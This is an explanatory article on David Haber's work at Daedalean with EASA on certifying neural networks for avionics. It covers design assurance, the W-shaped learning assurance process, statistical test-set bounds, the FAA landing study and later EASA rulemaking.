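# David Haber on certifying machine learning for safety-critical systems at Daedalean

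## The certification problem Haber worked on at Daedalean, up to early 2020

David Haber is a computer scientist who led machine learning at Daedalean, a Zurich company that builds camera-based avionics, and later co-founded the AI security company Lakera. At Daedalean he ran the company's side of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on what evidence would justify putting a neural network in an aircraft, given that nobody writes down the rules it follows. Aircraft software has to meet some of the most demanding requirements for evidence in engineering, and Haber has since argued that AI in general should meet comparable ones.

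### Daedalean and Haber's role

Luuk van Dijk, a software engineer who had worked at Google and SpaceX, and Anna Chernova, a mathematical biologist and helicopter pilot, founded Daedalean in 2016. According to *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot* (Head, 2019), the founders went through the tasks a candidate must perform for a commercial helicopter licence and found that 30 to 40 percent of them depend on the pilot's eyes. So the company began with software that finds a runway or a clear landing spot in camera images, and software that picks out other aircraft. Van Dijk told Whittle (2020), in *Swiss Startup Sees Artificial Intelligence as Key to UAM*, that the networks judged only whether a blob of pixels looked like an aircraft or whether a piece of land looked unobstructed, and left the decision to a pilot or a higher-level system. By August 2019, according to Avionics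 International (2019), Daedalean had more than 20 staff and had flown its cameras on a Volocopter air taxi prototype and a Cessna 180.

Haber's title varies by source. The programmes for two talks he gave in 2020 list him as Head of Deep Learning. The press release on the EASA project, preserved as Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), says he was Head of ML and led the project for the company. The dates of his employment are less certain. According to a machine-compiled career profile, Stackforce's *David Haber*, he joined as first employee in October 2016 and left in December 2020. This fits the company's history, but the profile is the only source for those dates. Some later biographies can suggest a much longer stay because they cover his whole career. Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues, in *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI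 apps from malicious prompts*, credit him with nine years in AI, and his own biography in SC Media's *David Haber* mentions more than ten years across finance, healthcare and aerospace. Daedalean can account for only about four of those years.

### How aircraft software gets approved

Certification starts with the harm that a failure could cause. Under ARP4754A, a guideline from the engineering society SAE International, a manufacturer lists what the aircraft and each of its systems must do, then works out what would happen if each function failed. The severity of the failure determines the function's design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E, as Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. Design assurance is the planned, documented work by which a developer shows that a system is correct enough for the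 harm its failure could cause, and the DAL determines how much of that work the developer must do.

For large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), pairs each class of failure with a target rate. This edition came out after Haber's time at Daedalean, but ARP4754A already used the same scale.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
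|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries; much heavier crew workload | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No target | E |

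A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so no test programme can observe the catastrophic rate directly. For hardware, engineers can calculate it. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation does not work for design errors, because a wrong line of code is in every copy of the program from the first flight, including any copy running on a backup computer. Exhaustive testing can find such errors in a simple device, but the FAA notes that engineers may be unable to list all the states of a complex one, let alone test them. The FAA accepts design assurance as the way to limit errors in complex devices.

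The usual standard for software is DO-178C, from the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. One of its central demands is traceability. Each requirement must be linked in both directions to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), every element of the source code at DAL A must trace back through two layers of software requirements to a system requirement. Code with no requirement behind it is a certification finding even if it works.

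DO-178C also requires coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised. At DAL C, the tests must execute every statement. The most critical software needs modified condition/decision coverage. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes this as tests that use every entry and exit point, drive every decision to each of its outcomes, and make every condition inside a decision both true and false. The full definition also requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning must sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. Three tests provide this coverage: gear up and low (the warning sounds), gear down and low (silence), and gear up and high (silence). These tests are informative because the programmer's branches divide all possible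 inputs into groups that the program treats alike, so a test at 300 feet is good evidence of how the program behaves at 299.

The standard is not strictly compulsory. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the agency's guidance on airborne software, describes it as one acceptable means of compliance. An applicant may propose another method if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it, but in 2019 no such method existed for neural networks.

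### Why the usual evidence fails for a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An image enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The last layer produces the answer, such as the position of a runway. The weights are arbitrary at the start of training, so the answers are useless. The training program then feeds in images for which the right answer is known, measures the network's error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times. Developers hope that the finished network generalises, meaning that it also answers correctly on images that were not used in training.

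Daedalean trained its networks on the ground and froze the weights before flight. Van Dijk told Head that he ruled out a network that kept learning in the air "because then I have no idea how to prove anything about it anymore."

The DO-178C chain fails at its first step when applied to a frozen runway detector. "Find the runway" is an easy requirement to write, but nobody knows how to refine it into exact conditions on pixels. Goodloe calls a requirement that allows such refinement an actionable specification, and asks what one would look like for a hummingbird. Gigabytes of labelled photographs provide examples of the right answer, but don't specify what the network should do with any other photograph.

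The link from requirements to code fails for a different reason. The code that runs a network is short and generic, mostly loops that multiply and add, and engineers can trace and test it in the ordinary way. But the same code could run a network that finds runways or one that finds cats. The two networks differ in their weights, and Durand and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can trace weights to requirements. There are often millions of weights, and different inputs use different subsets of them, so nobody can follow the effect of any single one. Their values come from data rather than from physics or a requirement, so a trace would have to go through the training data. The intermediate layers also form representations that people cannot interpret.

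Structural coverage, by contrast, is easy to achieve but worth very little. Because the code has few branches, running the network on a single photograph taken in clear weather can execute nearly every line without testing how it handles fog. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, but Goodloe judges that this target is also not difficult to reach and "not very meaningful either." *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a later attempt to meet the DO-178C objectives at DAL C with a network that reads airport signs, leaves out structural coverage of the network's code because the figures would not be representative. A neural network has no programmer-written branches that sort inputs into groups it treats alike, so success on one image does not guarantee success on a slightly different one.

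A network with frozen weights gives the same output every time for the same input, but engineers lack a way to predict its output for an input they have not tried. People often blame the certification problem on randomness instead. Van Dijk called the belief that AI is non-deterministic, and therefore uncertifiable, a widespread misperception, and he was right about the determinism.

### EASA's roadmap of February 2020

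The regulator, EASA, gave a similar diagnosis. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020), published about a month before the public report of the project with Daedalean, listed eight challenges. The broadest was that traditional design assurance does not suit machine learning, which depends heavily on preparing data, choosing an architecture and tuning the training. Because a learned component's behaviour is contained in its data, EASA expected difficulty in keeping a full description of the intended function and in tracing it to higher-level requirements. Like van Dijk, EASA distinguished non-determinism from unpredictability and identified unpredictability as the problem.

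Other items on the list concern what testing can establish. A model's output may vary with input changes too small for a person to notice. Without coverage analysis, developers cannot rule out unintended functions, though EASA thought that formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, might partly fill the gap. No standard measures of accuracy or error rate existed for aviation use. Models also suffer from bias (error from wrong assumptions in the learning) and variance (oversensitivity to the particular training sample). Elsewhere in the roadmap, EASA cites a network that distinguished wolves from dogs fairly accurately by detecting snow in the background. Some architectures, such as networks with feedback loops, raised harder questions than the convolutional networks common in computer vision. Learning during operation was incompatible with current certification processes.

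EASA expected the general safety requirement for aircraft systems, the European counterpart of the rule behind the FAA's table, to remain usable if someone developed new means of compliance for the parts that learn. Van Dijk had similarly told Head in July 2019 that he expected existing processes to work mostly unmodified except at the level of the subsystem containing the network. For that level, EASA proposed "learning assurance", a counterpart of design assurance that shifts scrutiny to the completeness and correctness of datasets, to bias and to measured performance. The joint project then set out the steps for learning assurance in the W-shaped process.

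The agency's roadmap also includes safety risk mitigation in case learning assurance falls short, for example keeping a human in command, or monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup. The agency sorted applications by how much they leave to the machine: Level 1 AI assists a human, Level 2 AI works in a team with one, and Level 3 AI acts with more autonomy. Based on industry's plans, EASA expected the first approvals in 2025 and autonomous commercial air transport from about 2035.

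### Haber's three questions

Haber presented the problem to engineers twice in the first half of 2020, once in *Opportunities and Challenges when Building AI for Autonomous Flight* (2020), a talk at the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, and once in *Certifying Neural Networks for Autonomous Flight* (2020), a May briefing for members of the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, an industry group. In the two abstracts, which are nearly identical, he calls neural networks necessary for autonomous flight and asks how a developer can convince regulators, and ultimately the public, that a model is robust to adversarial attacks. He also asks how anyone can prove that training and test datasets are exhaustive, and how to test edge cases when the input space is infinite and any mistake may be fatal. Van Dijk had already raised the general concern at Daedalean in *Airworthy AI; challenges of certification*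 (2018), which said that deep networks were the only feasible option and that they needed new methods of proof. Haber's version is more useful because it divides that concern into separate questions that engineers can work on.

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets it wrong. Goodloe defines robustness against such attacks exactly. A network N is locally robust at an image x₀ if N(x) = N(x₀) for every image x within a small distance δ of x₀. This is a rare example of an actionable specification, and software tools can check it, but the guarantee holds only around x₀. Durand and colleagues found that the formal tools were still too slow for real aerospace models in 2023. Most of the tools also measure change pixel by pixel, which suits sensor noise better than a shift in brightness or scale. Durand and colleagues also thought that an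 attacker was unlikely to tamper with the view of an entire airport, so ordinary variation between images is probably the stronger reason to care about robustness in a landing system.

No dataset can be literally exhaustive, because even ten conditions (cloud, sun angle, runway surface and so on) with ten settings each make ten billion combinations. A developer can only hope to show that the data cover a stated operational domain, the list of conditions in which the system is designed to work. The system must therefore also recognise an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data used to establish its performance. Van Dijk told Head that a network given such an input must in effect report "I have no idea what I'm seeing here" rather than announce a landing strip at random.

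The input space is finite but too large to test exhaustively. For a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images is about 24,000 digits long. Testing can therefore only sample the inputs, and the more harm a failure could do, the larger the sample must be. If a system passes n independent trials drawn from real operating conditions without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. In an illustrative hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues, failing to detect the runway is a major failure (DAL C), with a limit of one in 10,000 approaches. Showing that a system meets this limit would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. They class an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic, with a limit of one in a billion, which would require about three billion approaches without a failure.

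Haber's claim that any mistake is potentially fatal is fair for a network that flies the aircraft alone, but too strong for one whose output a pilot or another system checks. Daedalean planned to start with the easier case. In August 2019 it aimed to release a DAL C version of its autopilot by 2021 and to keep working towards DAL A, for which it gave no date.

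## The 2020 report with EASA and how learning assurance works

EASA and Daedalean worked together from July 2019 to March 2020 under an innovation partnership contract, which lets the agency study a technology early and gives the company access to EASA's certification experts. Haber led the work for Daedalean, and Guillaume Soudain, a senior software expert, led it for EASA. The two organizations produced a 135-page report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, and published a 104-page extract in March 2020.

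The report's steps for learning assurance form the W-shaped process, which EASA later called an essential finding of the project. Three later works describe the process in detail. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the 2021 follow-up report reissued with an extra appendix, summarises the process and corrects one piece of the original wording. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) explains the theory behind it. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) goes through Daedalean's landing system, the example used in the 2020 report, one objective at a time.

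### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements for the whole aircraft to requirements for a single piece of software, which the team builds at the bottom. The right arm runs back up through tests, each of which compares the result with the requirements at the same height. A learned component goes down and up twice, which makes a W. The first V ends with a trained model that has passed its tests on the development computers. In the second V, the team converts the model to run in the aircraft and tests it again, because the conversion may have changed its behaviour.

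Learning assurance starts with requirements, which are set through ordinary systems engineering. Daedalean's system helps the pilot of a small aircraft land on a hard-surface runway, by day and in good visibility, using one forward-looking camera. It must report where the aircraft is relative to the runway and how far it has strayed from the glide slope, the planned descent path. EASA lists the main conditions that make up the operational domain, including altitude, distance to the runway, sideways deviation, time of day and weather, as well as the brightness and contrast of the image. The engineers then decide which functions to give to neural networks. One network finds the runway and cuts out that part of the image, and a second works out the runway's geometry, including its corners, from the cut-out. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from that geometry. This division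 keeps the learned part small and its output easy to inspect, because a pilot or engineer can see whether the corners are in the right place.

**Data management.** The team collects and labels images, then divides them into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate models and a test set for measuring the final model. For landing guidance, annotators mark the four corners of the runway in every image, and reviewers check their work by hand and with statistical sampling. Balduzzi and colleagues borrow their quality criteria from the existing standard for aeronautical data. The images must come from the same distribution as those the camera will capture in service, and labelling errors must be small and average out to zero. If annotators always placed corners two pixels too far left, the network would learn the mistake, and a test set with the same fault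 would not expose it.

Consecutive images from one landing are nearly identical, so splitting the data at random would put near-copies of training images into the test set. Daedalean therefore took whole runways and landings into account when dividing the data. Separate groups prepared the development data and the test data, and the developers had no access to the test set.

**Learning process management.** Before training starts, the team writes down how it will choose a model: the candidate architectures, the quantity that training will minimise, the computers and software, and the performance it expects. It also chooses its metrics then, because a team that had already seen the results could pick the metric that made its model look best. For finding runways, EASA suggests recall, the share of real runways that the network finds, and precision, the share of reported runways that are real.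 For the box drawn around a runway, it suggests the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when the predicted and true boxes coincide and 1 when they do not overlap.

The team trains candidate models on the training set, compares them on the validation set, and repeats this with different settings until it has one model. It watches for overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images instead of learning the general pattern. Daedalean also repeated the training on different subsets of the data to check that the result did not depend on a small part of it.

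This loop should use only the training and validation sets, not the test set. Cima and colleagues clarify this and call the 2020 report's phrasing on the point "somewhat misleading". A team may compare several finished models on the test set, but it must control these comparisons carefully or it will invalidate the guarantee the test is meant to provide.

During **learning process verification**, the team runs the chosen model on the test set to estimate its error on unseen images and collect failures for the safety engineers to study. Daedalean also used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output, to see whether the network relied on something beside the runway. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more direct check on the network's internal representation. It argues that a developer should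 at least show that the model separates content from visual style and bases its predictions largely on content. It demonstrates this with a network that locates points on a runway, and describes the technical means for such evidence as still an open problem.

During **model implementation**, the team converts the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. During **inference model verification and integration**, it measures the execution time, memory use and accuracy of the converted model during inference (running the trained model). In EASA's example, most of the checking happens in these two steps. If the team tests the final version thoroughly, it needs to prove little about the training software, which was not designed to aviation standards.

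During independent data and learning verification, reviewers go back to the data and confirm that the team used each set as planned. Daedalean could show that nobody had used the test set during development because it did not label those images until the test phase. The reviewers also check whether the model's behaviour is consistent with the stated operational domain. If a network did badly whenever the runway was wet, for example, wetness should have been on the list of conditions. Requirements verification then returns to ordinary systems engineering, testing the complete system against the original requirements.

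Teams can go back a step, for instance to collect more images when accuracy is too low. Balduzzi and colleagues want them to assess whether each return undermines the guarantee, much as teams on conventional projects file problem reports.

### What a test set can prove

All these steps support the claim that engineers can predict a network's error in flight from its error on a finite set of images. Balduzzi and colleagues express this claim with two tolerances, δ and ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network's error on new data will exceed its error on the development data by less than ε. The difference between the two errors is the generalisation gap.

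The simplest result of this kind concerns the test set. Give each image an error between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the network places any runway corner more than five pixels from its true position and 0 otherwise. The true error is the average over all the images the system could meet in service, each weighted by how likely it is. For one fixed model and n independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error and the true error differ by more than e:

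P(|measured error − true error| > e) ≤ 2exp(−2ne²)

*PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) explains that the developer must fix the model first and then draw the test data independently. This is the mathematical reason for keeping the test set out of the training loop.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of being misled, and solving for n gives the sample size, n = ln(2/δ) / (2e²). The following numbers are illustrations, not requirements from the 2020 report. At 99.9 percent confidence, δ is 0.001 and ln(2/δ) is about 7.6, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 38,000 images. If the network fails on 2 percent of them, an engineer can be 99.9 percent confident that its true failure rate is between 1 and 3 percent. A tolerance of 0.001, which is ten times tighter, takes a hundred times as many images, or about 3.8 million.

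Comparing models on the test set also requires more test images. Each of 100 models has its own chance of looking better than it is, so the risk that at least one does can be up to 100 times as large as for a single model. Keeping the overall confidence at 99.9 percent with a tolerance of 0.01 raises the requirement from 38,000 images to about 61,000. This calculation assumes that all 100 models existed before anyone looked at the test results, so it doesn't apply if developers use one result to design the next model.

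The same reasoning shows why good results on the training set prove so little. Training picks one of all the possible settings of the weights, so a guarantee based on the training data has to cover every one of them. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. Again as an illustration, the formula then implies that about 110 billion training images would be needed for a tolerance of 0.01. Learning theory has subtler methods, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that EASA accepts in its own guidance that such bounds are typically too loose for large networks. The paper's solution is to check a network on every point of a discretised input space, which removes the gap but is infeasible for camera images. EASA's landing example combines bounds based on model complexity with evaluation on held-out data, and has to rely mostly on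 the evaluation.

When failures are rare, Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary because it doesn't account for the fact that averages of rare events vary less. *Understanding Understanding*, a 2024 paper on testing language models, compares it with the Chernoff bound, which accounts for this. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.00052 takes on the order of ten million samples with Hoeffding's inequality and fewer than 10,000 with the Chernoff bound.

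A larger difficulty for a camera system is that the samples must be independent. At 30 frames per second, 38,000 frames is 21 minutes of video, or about ten approaches of two minutes each. All the frames from one approach show the same runway in the same weather through the same lens. If low sun makes the network fail, it may do so on hundreds of frames in a row, and those failures amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The effective sample size may be closer to ten than to 38,000. Pai (2025) faces the same problem in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, with a network that reads "No Entry" signs on airport taxiways. He uses the inequality to derive a minimum of 26,393 independent samples for a tolerance of 0.012, and he acknowledges that successive images from a moving aircraft are not independent.

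The guarantee also applies only to new images from the same source as the test images. If a developer tests on Swiss runways in summer, the formula guarantees nothing about Norwegian runways in winter, no matter how many images are tested. The argument therefore depends as much on the work on the operational domain and representative data as on the mathematics.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

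Aviation sets its safety targets per flight hour. If a camera takes ten images a second, a network that fails on one image in a thousand will fail about 36 times an hour. A landing system that acted on each image separately therefore could not meet even the least strict target.

Testing the complete system does not solve the problem either, because it would take too long. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the limit for catastrophic failures requires about 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to reach that total. The landing display has a less demanding target because it only advises the pilot. EASA considers that it could contribute to failures up to the hazardous class, where the limit is one in 10 million hours. The same fleet would still need ten years to test it, and the testing would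 have to start again if the network were retrained.

The safety case must therefore be based on the whole system, with test data providing only some of its numbers. Pai's system, for example, processes 12 successive images and reports a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in no more than two of every 10,000 taxi operations. To meet that limit, Pai requires the network to miss the sign in no more than one image in ten. A fairly reliable system could therefore use a mediocre network, since it would miss only about one sign in 20,000 if the network's misses were independent from image to image.

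But the misses are not independent. In the worst case, whatever hides a sign in one image hides it in all 12, and the system overlooks one sign in ten. Pai uses independence only to set the requirements and says that developers must verify them on realistic, correlated data. This precaution is right because a good score per image is not evidence of a good score per landing unless someone has also measured how errors cluster. In Daedalean's design, conventional filtering of the position estimates over time is meant to stop errors from building up.

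A separate check on the network's output can further reduce the testing needed. Suppose a landing network gives dangerously wrong guidance once in 10,000 hours, and the check misses one such error in 1,000. Together they let a dangerous error through once in 10 million hours, which is the limit for hazardous failures. At 95 percent confidence, showing that the network meets its rate takes about 30,000 hours without a dangerous error, and showing that the check meets its rate takes about 3,000 errors caught without a miss. Both require a lot of testing but are possible. However, the 3,000 errors have to resemble the ones the network would make in service. Fog that hides the runway could also cause both the network and a check that relies on the same camera to fail.

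In a presentation that November, EASA (2020) summarised the report in two findings: a guarantee of generalisation is crucial to learning assurance, and traditional safety assessment is compatible with neural networks "with some adaptations."

### How much the project established

According to the March 2020 press release, preserved by Airscope, the report's quantitative analyses showed the "feasibility of guaranteeing safety for neural networks" at the appropriate levels of criticality. Aviation Today (2021) wrote that the report had established that neural networks were technically feasible in safety-critical avionics. Haber was more careful in the press release, saying that the collaboration had "a realistic chance of paving the way" for machine learning in safety-critical applications, and that "more work is required to bring neural networks to full certification." EASA called the report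 a first major step and noted that it rested on certain assumptions and a specific use case.

Haber's version fits the evidence better. The calculations show that a system containing an imperfect network can meet a demanding target if the data represent real operations and the network's errors rarely coincide with failures in the rest of the system. The developer of a particular aircraft still has to demonstrate that it meets those conditions.

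The report's approach suits Haber's question about adversarial attacks less well than his other two, because a bound on average error does not rule out a disastrous answer on a single image.

EASA acknowledges that, because the projects were limited in scope, neither the 2020 report nor the later FAA study explicitly captured the complete requirements for the example landing system and its components. Those requirements would be central to a real assessment.

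## How learning assurance was extended, tested and taken into rulemaking, 2020 to 2026

EASA and Daedalean began a second project in July 2020 and finished it in May 2021. Its report lists thirteen authors, six from EASA and seven from Daedalean, and Haber is not among them. Daedalean also carried out a study with the FAA from September 2020, and he is not among its sixteen authors either. If the career profile is right that he left in December 2020, he was at the company for only part of each project. Learning assurance grew out of the project he had led, but the work was now mainly done by others.

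### What the second project added

The 2020 report had dealt mostly with whether a network's measured error carries over to new images. Cima and colleagues examined how a team that already has a good model can move it onto an aircraft's computer, recognise images the model cannot handle, combine its answers over time, and explain them. Their example is a system that looks for other aircraft.

Existing collision-avoidance systems rely on other aircraft carrying compatible equipment, so they can miss a small drone without it. Daedalean's detector supplements these systems and needs only a camera. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network searches every tile, draws a box around anything it classes as an aircraft and gives each category a probability. An output of 0.45 for aeroplane, 0.45 for helicopter and 0.1 for no object means something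 is probably there but its type is unclear. A conventional tracker then joins the boxes from successive images into one track per aircraft.

The aircraft's computer has to deliver every answer on time, so engineers simplify the network before moving it there. They round its weights (quantisation) and may also remove parts that contribute little (pruning). If the system reports an object only when its confidence exceeds 0.5, and rounding lowers a distant aircraft's score from 0.503 to 0.498, the system no longer reports that aircraft. To keep the error bound established for the trained model without repeating the test, the team must show that the simplified version performs as well. Graphics processors, the usual chips for neural networks, raise a separate problem because it is difficult to show that they comply with EASA's hardware guidance. Cima and colleagues analyse these difficulties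 in an appendix that the agency withheld until January 2024.

The bound also depends on the images in service resembling the test images, so the system needs a runtime monitor that checks for out-of-distribution inputs. Such a monitor typically scores how unusual each image is and rejects any above a threshold. Making the threshold stricter reduces the number of images that get through and that the network cannot handle, but it also rejects more usable ones. The landing system in the FAA study had such a monitor, and Balduzzi and colleagues show unsuitable images that it missed. A safety analysis therefore has to assign the monitor its own error rate. The rest of the aircraft also has to respond to the monitor's warnings. If the detector feeds an automatic flight control system and low light degrades the detector's performance, Cima and colleagues expect a higher-level system to restore the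 safety margin.

The tracker protects against isolated mistakes. It reports a new track only after confirming it, and when the network misses an aircraft in one image, it can extrapolate from earlier positions. How much this helps depends on whether the mistakes come in runs, as with Pai's sign reader. Suppose a network is wrong on 3 percent of frames and the tracker fails only after three wrong frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given frames are all wrong is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0027 percent. If each error makes the next one 50 percent likely, the chance is 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75 percent, nearly 280 times as high. At one frame per second, the first system would fail about once in ten hours and the second 13 or 14 times an hour, although both networks have the same accuracy per frame.

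Balduzzi and colleagues estimated how long the landing system's errors stayed correlated. They also compared its raw position estimates with versions smoothed by a moving average and by a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with the aircraft's predicted position.

Explainability was the hardest of the new topics to define, because researchers use the word in conflicting senses. Cima and colleagues settle on two uses for explanations, which can help engineers check that they have identified the operating conditions correctly and help pilots judge the system's output. For example, the traffic detector can send the cockpit a small picture of each object it has found. If it reports a helicopter but the picture shows a traffic cone, the pilot can dismiss the alert without knowing anything about the network's weights. An engineer who saw the same picture would check whether the training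 data contained any cones, and might find that the team had overlooked a class of objects on the ground.

### The FAA study

The study with the FAA applied the W-shaped process to Daedalean's landing system. The partners wanted to know whether the process could satisfy the intent of FAA certification, and whether a camera could serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails or is jammed. The safety need is clear from EASA figures, cited by Balduzzi and colleagues, that 41 percent of accidents involving small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing.

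Daedalean flew the system in Florida on 31 March 2021, using an experimental Cessna 182, with FAA researchers present. Its two flights combined standard landings with robustness tests. Balduzzi and colleagues count eighteen approaches in their summary but plot twenty in their appendix. The second flight included difficult lighting. The camera had a fixed aperture and exposed each image for at most five milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than what the people on board saw.

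Balduzzi and colleagues judged that the system had performed well and that they understood its failures. According to press material carried by AVweb (2022), it recognised both runways from its training data and runways that were new to it. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but the sample is far too small to establish a failure rate. Even after twenty perfect approaches, the failure rate could still be as high as one in seven, at 95 percent confidence.

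The study is more useful as a trial of the method. Its authors worked through every step of the W and matched the steps to the objectives of DO-178C. They concluded that the process had produced evidence of generalisation and validated performance on unseen data, and had helped them explain and mitigate the shortcomings they found. However, they were judging their own company's process on its own product. According to Future Transport News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the FAA made the study public on 23 May 2022. It included a notice that the findings did not necessarily represent the FAA's views and were not FAA policy.

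### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA moved faster towards adopting the method. In April 2021 it published draft guidance for Level 1 AI, the class that assists a human, and acknowledged using findings from both projects with Daedalean. The draft included the landing system as a worked example. EASA issued the finished guidance that December, and its *The research objectives and expected outcome* names the W-shaped process as the basis for that guidance. A second issue in March 2024 refined the Level 1 guidance and extended it to Level 2, in which AI and humans work as a team.

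This guidance is not law, but EASA can apply it to a particular aircraft or device through special conditions, which are requirements written for a single project. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the agency will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and no machine learning in items at DAL A or B. A developer also cannot claim a lower assurance level for a network merely because it is a small part of a larger system. These limits exclude the DAL A autopilot that Daedalean had been working towards in 2019. The UK's Military Aviation Authority cites the EASA guidance in *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) and similarly recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed within a defined operational domain.

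EASA made its first formal regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Article 108 of the Act links those requirements to existing aviation law. Under the proposal, developers would have to define an operational domain, show that their data represent it, keep their datasets independent of one another and monitor the system in service. All but the last of these were central to the 2020 report.

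The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA has left generative models, reinforcement learning and knowledge-based systems for a future extension. A company that wanted to put a language model in a cockpit would therefore have to wait for further specifications or negotiate its own.

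NPA 2025-07 sets out only a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply it to the regulations for each area of aviation. In June 2026 the agency instead published a draft third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September lists the draft and the 2025 proposal, but neither a second proposal nor a final decision, so both were probably still to come. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) had given the end of 2027 as the date for the rulemaking task.

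The industry standard meant to support these rules is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on the standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It uses the W-shaped process and the term learning assurance, so it could spread the 2020 report's ideas well beyond EASA. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. The first issue would cover fixed, supervised models up to DAL C. In late October 2026 the standard was still a draft, with a new target of 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

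EASA fears that the standard will arrive too late to support its rules. The FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on how a developer built the model and too little on the model installed in the aircraft. It would prefer requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and completeness of the data, with evidence that the deployed system meets them.

The FAA has a point, since a team can follow every step conscientiously and still produce a poor model. But a regulator needs the development records as well as evidence from the finished model, because only the records can show whether the developers looked at the test images before choosing that model.

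### The American route, and research on higher-risk systems

The FAA has so far preferred to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The software suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. A bad suggestion would do little harm because the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the function is at DAL D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. They then agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy existing requirements. The agreement shows that a neural network can meet those requirements without special rules, at least when a failure would do little harm.

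A system that lands an aircraft without a pilot poses a much harder problem. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical system that uses cameras on the nose and both wings to steer an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. They organise the safety case around three "overarching properties". *Intent* means the specification captures what the system should do. *Correctness* means the system meets that specification in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means anything else in the system causes no unacceptable harm.

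This structure requires developers to argue that any behaviour not called for by the requirements is harmless, instead of tracing every weight to a requirement. For a large network, that may be no easier. Paul and colleagues call their results promising but say the approach needs more work. They assigned DAL A to the system for research purposes, so the study offers a way to organise evidence for the most critical functions but sets no precedent for approving one.

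### The dispute over black boxes

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, argues that black-box systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation. It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and investigators to be able to examine a system after a failure. It also warns that AI may invent an answer when it reaches the limits of its operational domain, without alerting the crew.

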